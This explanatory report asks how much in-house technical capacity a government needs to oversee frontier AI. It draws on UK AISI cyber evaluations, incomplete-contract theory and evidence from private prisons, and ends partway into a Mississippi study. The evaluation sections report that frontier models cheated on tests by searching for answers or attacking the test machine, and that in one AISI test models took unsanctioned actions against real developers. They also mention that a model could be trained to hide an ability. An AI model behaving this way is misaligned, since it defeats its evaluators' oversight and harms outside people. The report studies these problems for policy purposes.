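# How much in-house technical capacity a state needs to oversee advanced AI

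## What a government needs to be able to do to oversee advanced AI

To oversee advanced AI, a government needs to find out what frontier models can do, judge whether that is acceptable, and act on the judgement. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them. Much of the oversight work is technical. A government can do it with its own staff, tools and computers (in-house capacity), pay an outside body to do it while staying responsible for the outcome (contracting out), or make the AI companies pay for outside checks. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have made different choices. Governments have faced the same choice over prisons, warships and aircraft, and economists have a formal theory of when to provide a service in-house and when to buy it.

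Before a company releases a new model, for example, a government may want to know whether the model would give real help to someone attacking computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with its own testers, has published much of the detailed evidence on this question.

### From the question to a score

"Real help" is too vague to test. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum compared the danger thresholds that its member companies publish and found two recurring criteria: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks (known in the field as "uplift"), and whether it can carry out a whole attack with no human involved. The companies' specific thresholds still differ. Amazon's concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge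 of the subject, while one of Meta's thresholds concerns an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. The Forum acknowledges that each developer must use its own judgement about what counts as "significant", and that the frameworks mostly don't address highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. A government that adopts a company's threshold also adopts the company's priorities, which may leave out the very attackers the government cares about.

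Someone then has to build an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Uplift and autonomy need different evaluations. Testing uplift requires human participants, so AISI commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The uplift was statistically insignificant, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. A trial of that size could have missed a modest effect, and its result was soon out of date. By June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues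 had concluded that the AI agents of April 2026, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, made offensive skills much more widely available than the chatbots of 2025 had.

To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, evaluators need a system for it to attack. The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A cyber range is harder. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks in which experts have arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain, and the attacker starts with a foothold in the network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

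Whoever builds the test also has to keep it secret, or "held out". *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists leakage among the standard weaknesses of AI benchmarks: a model that has trained on the test questions scores well on them and then does badly in real use. Even a secret test becomes obsolete as models improve. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower test suite on every attempt, so the suite could not measure how much further the model's ability extended. A government therefore has to keep building new tests, because each one will be obsolete within a year or so.

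A tester also needs access to the model before the company releases it, which is called pre-deployment access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model itself, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be "black-box", where the tester can only send queries and read the answers, or "white-box", where the tester can inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. Information includes the company's own test results and the details of its safeguards. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, too little time for a trial like RAND's, which ran from September to January. If testers wait for the public version, its safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do.

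A government also needs to be able to do elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Compute, meaning specialised computers and time on them, is the part of this that testers can measure most easily. They count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. One recent model could reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take about four hours when it had 50 million. In AISI's experiments with the firm Irregular, described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. These costs add up because a reliable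 estimate requires many tasks and several repeats of each.

Companies do their own elicitation, and outsiders often cannot tell how hard they tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point because the developer's framework lists sensible techniques, such as prompt engineering and extra training, but offers no evidence that they match a real attacker's efforts.

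### Why a low score is hard to read

A low score can mean that the model is safe or that the test is weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. In April 2026 an early version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the technology that controls physical equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that this failure showed little about the model's skill with industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. AISI found that a later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

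A score can also be falsely low because the token budget ran out, the company's safeguards were still on, or the tester gave up after too few attempts. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer could even train a model to hide a particular ability. A careful tester can eliminate some of these explanations. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. If it has levelled off, a low score means more, but how much more is unsettled. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) held that existing tests could not rule out a given harmful capability, and in 2026 AISI was still working out how large a budget a test needs before a failure is informative. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore argues that a capability claim without details of the elicitation is only a claim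 about one testing set-up.

High scores can mislead too. The ranges that AISI used in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them was evidence about attacks on small, weakly defended networks and didn't show whether models could breach well-defended ones. Models also cheat by breaking the rules of the task, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the machine that runs the test. Every model that AISI examined for cheating attempted it some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. A government that buys test results needs to know whether the seller checked the transcripts this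 way.

AISI's latest result, reported on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, is harder to explain away. In every completed run, the two OpenAI models solved a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it, so the range separates stronger models from weaker ones. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes underlying ability, and a member of the public using the released product would not necessarily get the same help.

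### Other people's results, incidents and the decision

Most evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside their models. The developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally, and they also fund some of the outside evaluators. So even a government with excellent testers will spend much of its effort checking tests run by others. It has to find out who ran each test, what access they had, and what interest they had in the result. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports disclose this information, arguing that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game the process.

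Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and that some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. A government without staff who could assess these claims would have had to choose whom to believe.

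Sources disagree about whether the people who weigh evidence must also run tests. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the skills are probably very different and that one organisation gains little from doing both. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises public bodies to build their expertise by carrying out audits themselves. The essay is persuasive about the division of labour inside a large assessment. But a reviewer with no testing experience might never think to ask about the token budget, the switched-off safeguards or the hand-read transcripts, and that favours keeping at least some practitioners among the reviewers.

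Governments sometimes have to investigate incidents. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 evaluation attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges. Its investigators later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some aimed at real software developers, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes. Such an investigation requires complete logs and people who can reconstruct what an agent did. In-house testing also carries risks, since the government's own tests caused this incident.

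Finally, a government has to decide how to respond to test results. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice was for defenders, but a government might also want the company to strengthen its safeguards, limit who can use the model, or hold it back. A test score can't settle which of these to choose, because the ability that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find and patch it. Someone has to weigh the risk against the benefit and be accountable for the decision.

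### Capacity, authority and access

To hold a model back, a state needs technical capacity, such as good testers, as well as legal authority and access. Technical capacity is the ability to carry out a step in oversight competently. Legal authority is the right to demand something of a company or to forbid it. Access means having the model, the information and the time. A state can have any one of these without the others.

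*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an opinion piece, argues that testing makes sense only where the law forbids companies to deploy dangerous systems. Its author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. There may have been such cases since, and the conclusion goes too far, since Britain could warn network defenders without any power over OpenAI. But a government needs legal power to stop a release, however skilled its staff are.

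An institution with plenty of expertise can still fail to secure the access it needs to test an AI system. Ho and colleagues describe an elite American law school, with its own specialists in AI governance, that nearly signed a licence for an AI product that barred it from any "test or review" of the system. The clause was removed late in negotiations. The opposite failure gets less attention. A regulator may have every power to demand a model but employ nobody who would know how to examine it. When access depends on a company's goodwill, the company also decides how many days the testers get.

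### Four ways to get a step done

State employees can do the oversight work. They can handle classified material and do not depend on AI companies for income, but they are expensive, and a government cannot quickly hire more when several models arrive at once.

Contractors can do this work on commission from the state, as RAND did with its trial. This gives the state access to specialists it does not need all year, but specifying and supervising their work takes effort.

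The state can give grants to independent bodies, such as universities and non-profit testers, which choose their own methods. Thurnherr and colleagues think this approach is good for experimentation and replication but weaker on quality control, because the government may know little about how the grantee built the test.

The law can instead require the AI company to pay an outside evaluator to check its model, which puts the cost on the firm that profits from it. Unless the rules provide otherwise, the company also chooses the evaluator. Stein and colleagues warn that auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit selects them, because they want it to select them again. Still, this check involves an outsider, unlike the company's internal testing.

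AISI already mixes these arrangements in its cyber work. It built ranges itself, commissioned the uplift trial, and ran experiments in parallel with Irregular. A country can therefore choose a different arrangement for each step. But Thurnherr and colleagues observe that a person may need detailed knowledge of how a test was developed to interpret its results. Some of that knowledge is lost when one body builds the test and another interprets the results.

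They suggest that governments develop tests in-house when the tests draw on classified knowledge of biological weapons. For black-box tests of cyber misuse, they would fund several outside bodies and perhaps require companies to develop tests too. Stein and colleagues similarly propose that public bodies be directly involved in the deeper and more sensitive model tests, and that a supervised private market handle most of the rest. The two papers share several contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Stein and colleagues also base their proposal on nine existing audit regimes, recording who does the auditing in each but not measuring how well it works. The advice on cyber tests dates from January 2025, before any model could take over a simulated corporate network. If these tests now produce workable attacks, more of the material may be too sensitive to share with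 outside bodies.

Even a state that buys nearly everything has to remain an informed buyer, with enough expertise of its own to specify a supplier's work, judge it and, if necessary, reject it. Stein and colleagues estimate, in what they call a rough first approximation, that a jurisdiction the size of the United States could need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks stay high. A state therefore has to work out which of the four arrangements is best for each step, from setting the threshold to making the decision, and the minimum of people, money and computers it must keep whatever it buys.

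## What incomplete-contract theory says about making and buying

In economics, the "make or buy" decision is the choice between doing a task in-house and paying someone else to do it. If a government could write down everything it wanted, the choice would hardly matter, because it could put the same demands into a contractor's agreement or an employee's job description. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) makes this point about prisons and electricity companies, arguing that with a complete contract, a government could control a private firm without owning it.

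Real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they can't specify everything that matters in terms a court can enforce. A contract for AI testing signed in January can't list the techniques that will get the best performance out of a model released in October. Someone has to decide such things later, and it matters a good deal who has the right to decide them.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

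Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They define ownership of an asset as holding the residual control rights over it. Suppose a publisher has paid a printer for a fixed number of copies and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not cover a second run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether it happens. If the printer owns the press, the printer can refuse, and can therefore charge more for agreeing.

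The danger grows when one side depends on the other. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a Nobel lecture, describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine may lawfully supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. Bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant too much, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Economists use the term "hold-up" for exploiting the other side's dependence to get better terms after the contract is signed. A power company that expects this may build its plant in a less convenient place, between several mines.

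Buying the mine would remove the threat, but it would also give the mine's manager less reason to look for a better way of digging. As an employee, she would need permission to try one, and the new owner could take part of the gain.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as only the right to exclude others from an asset. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm, including its staff and equipment. The paper gives the example of a yacht with a skipper, a chef and a rich passenger. By spending 100 to learn a new cuisine, the chef can add 240 to the value of the trip, but only this passenger will pay for it. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 three ways and gets 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so the chef doesn't learn. If the passenger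 owns it, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the passenger alone and gets 120, which covers the cost.

A state that owns its cyber range can likewise replace a weak tester without losing the range, and its testers have reason to learn the skills the state values. If the state instead hires a firm that has its own range, it loses access to that range when it drops the firm.

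Ownership does not give the state better information. Grossman and Hart assume that any audit an owner can carry out on a subsidiary is also possible when the subsidiary is a separate company, though they concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes itself be a residual right. Moving testers onto the state's payroll gives the state the power to order them to stop cutting corners, but it won't reveal which of them are doing so.

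### Cutting costs and improving quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built these ideas into a model of public services. A single manager runs a facility, such as a prison, either as a private contractor or as a government employee. The contract or job description covers a basic service at an agreed price. The manager can then put effort into two things that it does not cover: effort e goes into finding cheaper ways to work, and effort i into raising quality. The benefit to society, B, and the cost to the manager, C, are

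B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

where B₀ and C₀ belong to the basic service. The money saved is c(e), and b(e) is the quality lost as a side effect of saving it. The value of the improvements, after paying for them, is β(i). The effort itself costs the manager e + i. More effort brings more savings and more improvements, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.

Both sides can observe all of this, but neither can prove it to a court. Economists call b(e) a loss of non-contractible quality, meaning quality that a contract cannot enforce. Saving money this way is called quality shading, and it does not break the contract. Once the manager has ideas to offer, the two sides can renegotiate, and in the model they split the gains from any new agreement equally.

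In the ideal case, the manager would choose e and i to make the total gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i, as large as possible. That means adding effort until one more unit of it brings in exactly one more unit of benefit. If c′(e) stands for the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ likewise for the extra damage and the extra improvement, the conditions are

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

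A private contractor holds the residual control rights and needs nobody's permission to cut costs. The contractor keeps the whole saving, and the government bears the whole loss of quality. A quality improvement, on the other hand, earns the contractor nothing until the government agrees to pay for it, and bargaining then gives the contractor half its value. So a contractor chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

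The contractor ignores the damage b, so it cuts costs too far. It also does too little to improve quality, because half the reward goes to the government.

A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of idea. The government will count the damage before it approves a saving, so the two sides bargain over c − b. But the government could also dismiss the employee and have a successor carry out part of the idea. Hart and colleagues use λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, for the share of the gains that the government would lose without this particular employee. It is 1 if nobody else could do the job and 0 if anyone could. The two sides bargain only over that share, and the employee gets half of it:

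(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The employee weighs savings against quality correctly but gets at most half the gain from any idea, and so puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. A higher λ strengthens the employee's incentives.

A contractor therefore always has lower costs. Quality may be higher or lower, because the contractor sacrifices more quality to save money but, unless λ is 1, also innovates more. Contracting out is clearly better when cost-cutting does little damage, or when there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues put refuse collection in this group. They also favour private weapons makers, because the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation is very valuable.

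In-house provision is clearly better only when the damage from cost-cutting cancels out most of the saving, and when either quality improvements matter little or employees have nearly as much reason as contractors to make them. Hart and colleagues think prisons come close to meeting both conditions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration make the arithmetic easy and do not come from any real service. Let c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = θ × c(e) and β(i) = 4√i. Here θ (theta) is the quality lost for each unit of money saved. At θ = 0 savings are harmless, and at θ = 1 the damage cancels them out. (Hart and colleagues assume that extra cuts do at least as much damage as earlier ones. Here the damage tails off along with the savings, but the conditions above still give the right answers.)

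The extra saving from a little more effort is 2/√e, so a contractor stops at e = 4, having saved 8 and done damage of 8θ. On quality the contractor stops at i = 1, with improvements worth 4. After subtracting the 5 units of effort, the total gain over the basic service is

7 − 8θ

An employee with λ = 1 also chooses i = 1, but cuts costs only to e = (1 − θ)², which makes the total gain

3 + 3(1 − θ)²

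The two totals are equal at θ = 1/3, and in-house provision gives the higher total above that. If the government could capture half the value of the employee's ideas without the employee (λ = 0.5), the in-house total falls to 1.75 + 1.75(1 − θ)², and in-house provision gives the higher total only when θ exceeds about 0.63.

| Quality lost per unit saved (θ) | Ideal | Contractor | Employee, λ = 1 | Employee, λ = 0.5 |
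|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.33 | 5.78 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 2.53 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 2.19 |
| 0.63 | 4.55 | 1.96 | 3.41 | 1.99 |
| 0.90 | 4.04 | −0.20 | 3.03 | 1.77 |

Both arrangements fall short of the ideal at every value of θ. With well-motivated employees, wrongly keeping a harmless task in-house loses 1 unit, while wrongly contracting out a task with θ = 0.9 loses more than 3. Above θ = 0.875, using a contractor leaves society worse off than if nobody had had any ideas.

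Contracting out can be the right choice even when it lowers quality. When λ = 0.5, the contractor's quality falls below the employee's once θ exceeds about 0.30, but contracting remains the better choice up to 0.63, because the savings are worth more than the lost quality.

### Shortcuts in AI testing

An evaluator on a fixed fee can save money by skimping on elicitation, for instance by making fewer attempts or using off-the-shelf prompts. It can also reuse old tests instead of writing new held-out ones, or leave the transcripts unread. The client still gets a score, but it may be too low. In AI evaluation, θ is the harm from these shortcuts per pound saved.

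A government can lower θ by writing a better contract. It can specify the token budget, number of repeats and delivery of complete logs, which are all easy to count. It would struggle to specify ingenuity in prompting, or to prove in court that a new test was easier than it looked. So θ is probably low for running an existing test suite with fixed settings and high for elicitation and test design.

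For some shortcuts θ may well be above 1, meaning that they do more damage than they save. Hart and colleagues leave this case out of their model, though they recognise that it could happen in practice, for example if a contractor doesn't train prison guards. An evaluator who skips the transcripts saves a few days' pay but may miss that a dangerous model failed for a trivial reason. Hart expects the two sides to renegotiate in such cases, with the government paying to have the quality restored, but the contractor would still put too much effort into finding these cuts.

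But the government has to notice the cut before it can renegotiate. The model fits badly here because both sides in it can observe everything, whereas a government with no testers of its own may not realise that the elicitation was thin. It also couldn't recognise a better test and offer to pay more for it, which removes the contractor's reward for improving quality. In the worked example, i then drops to zero and the gain from contracting falls from 7 − 8θ to 4 − 8θ. Hiring testers under a manager who doesn't understand testing would not solve the problem, because public employees also need a boss who can recognise good work.

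λ could easily be low in a government testing team. When a tester invents a better elicitation method, it stays in the team's code, where colleagues can use it without her. Fixed pay scales and slow promotion may shrink her share of the gain further. The model leaves out the manager's option of taking a better-paid job at an AI company, and any interest the manager has in safety for its own sake. These omissions have opposite effects, and the size of either is guesswork.

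Innovation is valuable too, because tests become obsolete so quickly. In AI evaluation, cost-cutting can do serious damage and new ideas can bring large gains, and for that combination the model yields no general answer on whether to make or buy. Hart and colleagues find the same problem with schools and hospitals. They expect competition to discourage private schools from cutting quality, since parents can move their children, but they trust it less with hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. A government that buys AI tests without experts of its own is more like the patient, because it may not be able to tell when a supplier has skimped on the tests.

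### Dependence, loyalty and motive

Hold-up is not central to the basic model, but Hart and colleagues illustrate it by imagining a private firm that runs American foreign policy under a contract setting out a policy towards each country. When Russia renounces communism, the government has to pay the firm to change course, whereas it could give a diplomat on its staff new instructions. In principle the firm could pay a huge sum in advance for the right to extract such payments later, but no firm is likely to be rich enough. Their 1996 draft contrasts this with towing cars, a routine service with few surprises, where a contract can cover almost everything that matters.

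AI oversight is unpredictable, so a government may want its testers to drop this month's plan when a new model appears or an incident needs investigating. It may also have made specific investments, which are worth much less outside one relationship. For example, its staff may have learned a contractor's tools, and its danger thresholds may refer to that contractor's tests. A contractor who knows this can charge heavily for every change. Public employees can have hold-up power too. Hart notes that buying the coal mine achieves little if nobody else can run it, and an agency that depends on one brilliant tester still has this problem after hiring her. Her scarcity gives her a high λ, and so good incentives, but it also gives her leverage over the agency.

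Employing people directly can also let a government act sooner. Hart and colleagues point out that a government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason, but would have to wait for a private army to clearly breach its contract, by which time it might be too late.

The economist Oliver Williamson put loyalty at the centre of *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999). He argued that some tasks of a sovereign state, with foreign affairs as his leading example, require probity, by which he meant loyalty to the state's mission and honesty in carrying it out. A public bureau gives its staff secure jobs and weak financial incentives. This makes it look inefficient, but it also means staff gain little by cutting corners or serving someone else's interests. Even so, Williamson regarded the public bureau as a last resort. Dagdeviren and Robertson, who examined private provision of water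 and sanitation, reject that ranking because they think the theory behind it is underdeveloped.

But the probity argument doesn't depend on the ranking. It applies well to testers who handle classified knowledge of biological weapons, or who learn before the public does that an unreleased model is dangerous. It has little bearing on running a published benchmark.

Non-profit suppliers are a possible middle way. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001) that managers of a non-profit can take its surplus only as perks, such as nicer offices or lighter work, which are worth less to them than cash. They therefore gain less from quality shading and do less of it. Hart regards this as a partial remedy, because a non-profit can still use its savings to raise salaries. Non-profit status also does not remove the conflict of interest when the company being tested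 pays the supplier.

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak's *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001) considers suppliers who care about the result itself. It concludes that when contracts are incomplete, the party that values the public good most should own it, even if the other party's investment matters more. Grossman and Hart's theory of private firms instead gives ownership to the side whose investment matters most. Besley and Ghatak's result could favour the state as owner of a test suite, but it could equally favour a charity that cares more about catastrophic risks than the government of the day does.

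A state that buys can also choose how much to put into one contract. Hart compares hiring a single firm to build and run a prison with hiring a separate firm for each job. A firm that does both has a reason to make the prison easy to run, unlike one that only builds it, but it also gains from design choices that save money at the expense of quality. Hart concludes that separate contracts are better when the government can specify the building well but not the service, and a joint contract is better when the reverse is true.

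For AI tests, the equivalent choice is whether the firm that writes a test suite should also run it. A firm that only writes the tests may produce code that others find hard to use. A firm that does both may write tests that are cheap to run but don't reveal much. Combining the jobs makes sense if the state can check how well the firm runs the tests more easily than it can check the tests themselves. If it can check neither, as may be true of elicitation on an unfamiliar model, neither contract protects it much.

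### Objections to the foundations

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory's foundation in 1999. They argued that if both sides know the facts and the only problem is that a court doesn't, the contract can set up a game that makes it worthwhile to tell the truth. Hart explains the idea with the coal mine. The mine's manager announces what it costs her to supply the coal, and the contract bases her payment on that figure. If the power plant thinks the true cost is lower, it can challenge her, and she pays a large fine to a third party. She must then say whether she will supply at a price halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she told the truth, she would lose money at that price, so she refuses, and the plant pays a fine for its false challenge. If she agrees, she reveals that she lied, and the plant collects her fine. Because she foresees all this, she tells the truth from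 the start, and the contract gets the incentives right without relying on ownership.

Hart accepts the logic of Maskin and Tirole's argument. Theorists can rule out such games by assuming that the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties and can always renegotiate, but he calls these assumptions strong and is uncomfortable with them. His main reply is that eighteen years after the argument was published, he knew of no real contract that used such a game. He infers that people are not fully rational and that the theory has to start from that assumption.

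In a newer model by Hart and John Moore, people treat the contract as a guide to what is fair and give grudging service when they feel short-changed. Hart tested this in laboratory experiments with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Buyers could either fix a price in advance or set a range and choose a price from it later. Sellers often retaliated against buyers who left the range open, even though they had to pay to do so. They rarely retaliated against a fixed price, even one that left them no profit. Buyers earned more by fixing the price, although the open range would have been the better deal if sellers had been fully rational and never retaliated. A testing contract that lets the state redirect the work at will may cause similar resentment, though student volunteers trading imaginary goods are weak evidence about professional evaluators.

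Hart admits that there is still no tractable, widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts. The 1997 model is best used to see whether each consideration favors making or buying. Nobody could measure θ for an AI evaluation precisely enough to compare it with a threshold of 0.33.

The model also assumes a government that wants exactly what society wants. Hart and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a firm will pay a bribe for a valuable contract (up to half the total gain in their example), while a would-be public manager with no job security would pay nothing. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will keep too much in-house.

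They do not consider a further risk in oversight, that a government that has invested in an AI company, or relies on its products, may prefer a reassuring result. Its residual control rights over its own testers let it withhold their report. That is a reason to let some outside body test models and publish what it finds, even if the state's testers are better.

### What American cities keep in-house

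City governments give some idea of whether officials choose the way the theory predicts. *Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, 2007) studied 1,043 American cities, which provided 60% of their services using only their own employees, 20% with at least some private contracting, and 12% through other public agencies. Levin and Tadelis asked 23 city managers to rate 30 services on how hard quality is to measure, how unpredictable the work is, and how hard a contractor is to replace, then combined the answers into a single score for contracting difficulty.

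Police work ranked as the hardest service to contract for, and vehicle towing and meter reading as the easiest. Nearly 90% of cities used their own employees for policing, while more than 80% hired private firms for towing. Across all services, a one-standard-deviation increase in contracting difficulty was associated with an eight-percentage-point drop in the chance of privatisation, or about 40% in relative terms. Cities were also less likely to privatise the services whose quality residents cared about most.

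This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the cities chose well. It also doesn't show which problem drives the pattern. The managers' three ratings were so closely correlated that Levin and Tadelis could not separate the effects of poor measurement, hold-up and the need for flexibility. AI evaluation would probably score high on all three.

Legal work was an exception. City managers rated it hard to contract for, yet cities often hired outside lawyers. Levin and Tadelis point out that lawyers usually charge for their time, so the city does not have to define a good result in advance. A government could likewise hire specialist AI testers by the day and have its own staff direct them. Paying by the day would remove the contractor's incentive to keep costs down, and with it much of the incentive to skimp on quality.

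The largest cities privatised most, and the smallest were the most likely to buy services from another public agency, perhaps because they could not run every service efficiently on their own. A small country that cannot afford a full team of AI testers could similarly buy evaluations from another government.

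## Private prisons and quality that contracts do not capture

Hart and colleagues applied their model mainly to prisons, and researchers have since compared private and public prisons in several places. In a private prison, a company runs the building and employs the guards, while courts still decide who goes there. The model predicts that private prisons will cost less but have lower quality where a contract can't enforce it.

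### What a prison contract can enforce

Much of a prison's work is easy to write into a contract. When Hart and colleagues were writing, the American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions, 38 of them mandatory. The food standards cover the number of meals, the calories and the hours between meals. Nashville's 1990 contract with the Corrections Corporation of America required the company to win accreditation within two years, so a manager who saved money by serving smaller meals would have risked breaking the contract.

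The use of force is harder to specify. The mandatory standard permitted it "only as a last resort", but nobody can list in advance every situation in which a guard might face that choice. The Nashville contract let guards use non-deadly force to enforce any prison rule or order. The standards also called for 120 hours of training in an officer's first year but gave little idea of how good the training or the officer had to be.

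Private prisons save money mainly by paying guards less. Hart and colleagues estimated that a private prison costs perhaps 10% less per prisoner than a public one. Labour made up two-thirds of the cost and public guards earned about 15% more than private ones, so the difference in pay roughly accounts for the whole saving. Part of that difference was a union premium, which a company can avoid without making the prison worse. The rest came from hiring less qualified guards. Hart and colleagues thought the loss of quality might cancel out the saving, so they favoured public prisons, most firmly for maximum-security prisoners, whose guards prevent violence largely by threatening force.

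Their own evidence was thin. In one Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in 15 months, against 21 and 51 at two public prisons, but the state's evaluators suspected that the prisons recorded injuries differently.

The other case was an immigration detention centre in New Jersey run by Esmor, a company that had won the contract by assuming lower wages than its rival. The contract specified the types of worker to hire but still let Esmor hire former warehouse guards, which was quality shading. Esmor also skimped on training, which the contract did not allow. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Government officers had been working in the building, but Esmor had told its guards not to share information with them, and the immigration service had done little to enforce even the enforceable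 terms.

### Safety in American contract prisons

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) compared 14 prisons run by three companies with 14 federal prisons of similar size, location and security level, using records from fiscal years 2011 to 2014. The contract prisons did worse in six of the eight categories. These are some of the monthly averages.

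| Per 10,000 inmates per month | Contract prisons | Federal prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults on other inmates | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Assaults on staff | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Weapons found | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Guilty findings for serious misconduct | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| Positive drug tests | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Inmate deaths | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A few prisons accounted for some of the differences between contract and federal prisons. Staff at the contract prisons confiscated 4,849 mobile phones, 82% of them at two prisons, while staff at the federal prisons confiscated 400. One of those two contract prisons stood beside a public road, and people threw phones over the fence. Higher confiscation counts can also result from more thorough searches.

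The more serious problem is that the two groups of prisons held different populations. In January 2014, 72% of inmates in the contract prisons came from Mexico, whereas non-citizens of all nationalities made up only about 12% of inmates in the federal group. The inspector general did not adjust for this. GEO Group, one of the three companies, objected that the two groups were not comparable and argued that the data showed contract prisons to be at least as safe. GEO had contracts to protect, but the Bureau of Prisons also warned that differences between inmates could affect the figures. The comparison is a reason to look for quality shading, but it can't establish how much there was.

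### Longer stays in Mississippi, more reoffending in Florida

Mississippi's prison assignments offer a way around the selection problem. The state filled private beds first, within about two weeks of their opening, so a man's chance of going to a private prison depended partly on whether new beds happened to open during his sentence. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) used this timing to study 26,593 prison terms that began between 1996 and 2004, about a fifth of which included time in a private prison.

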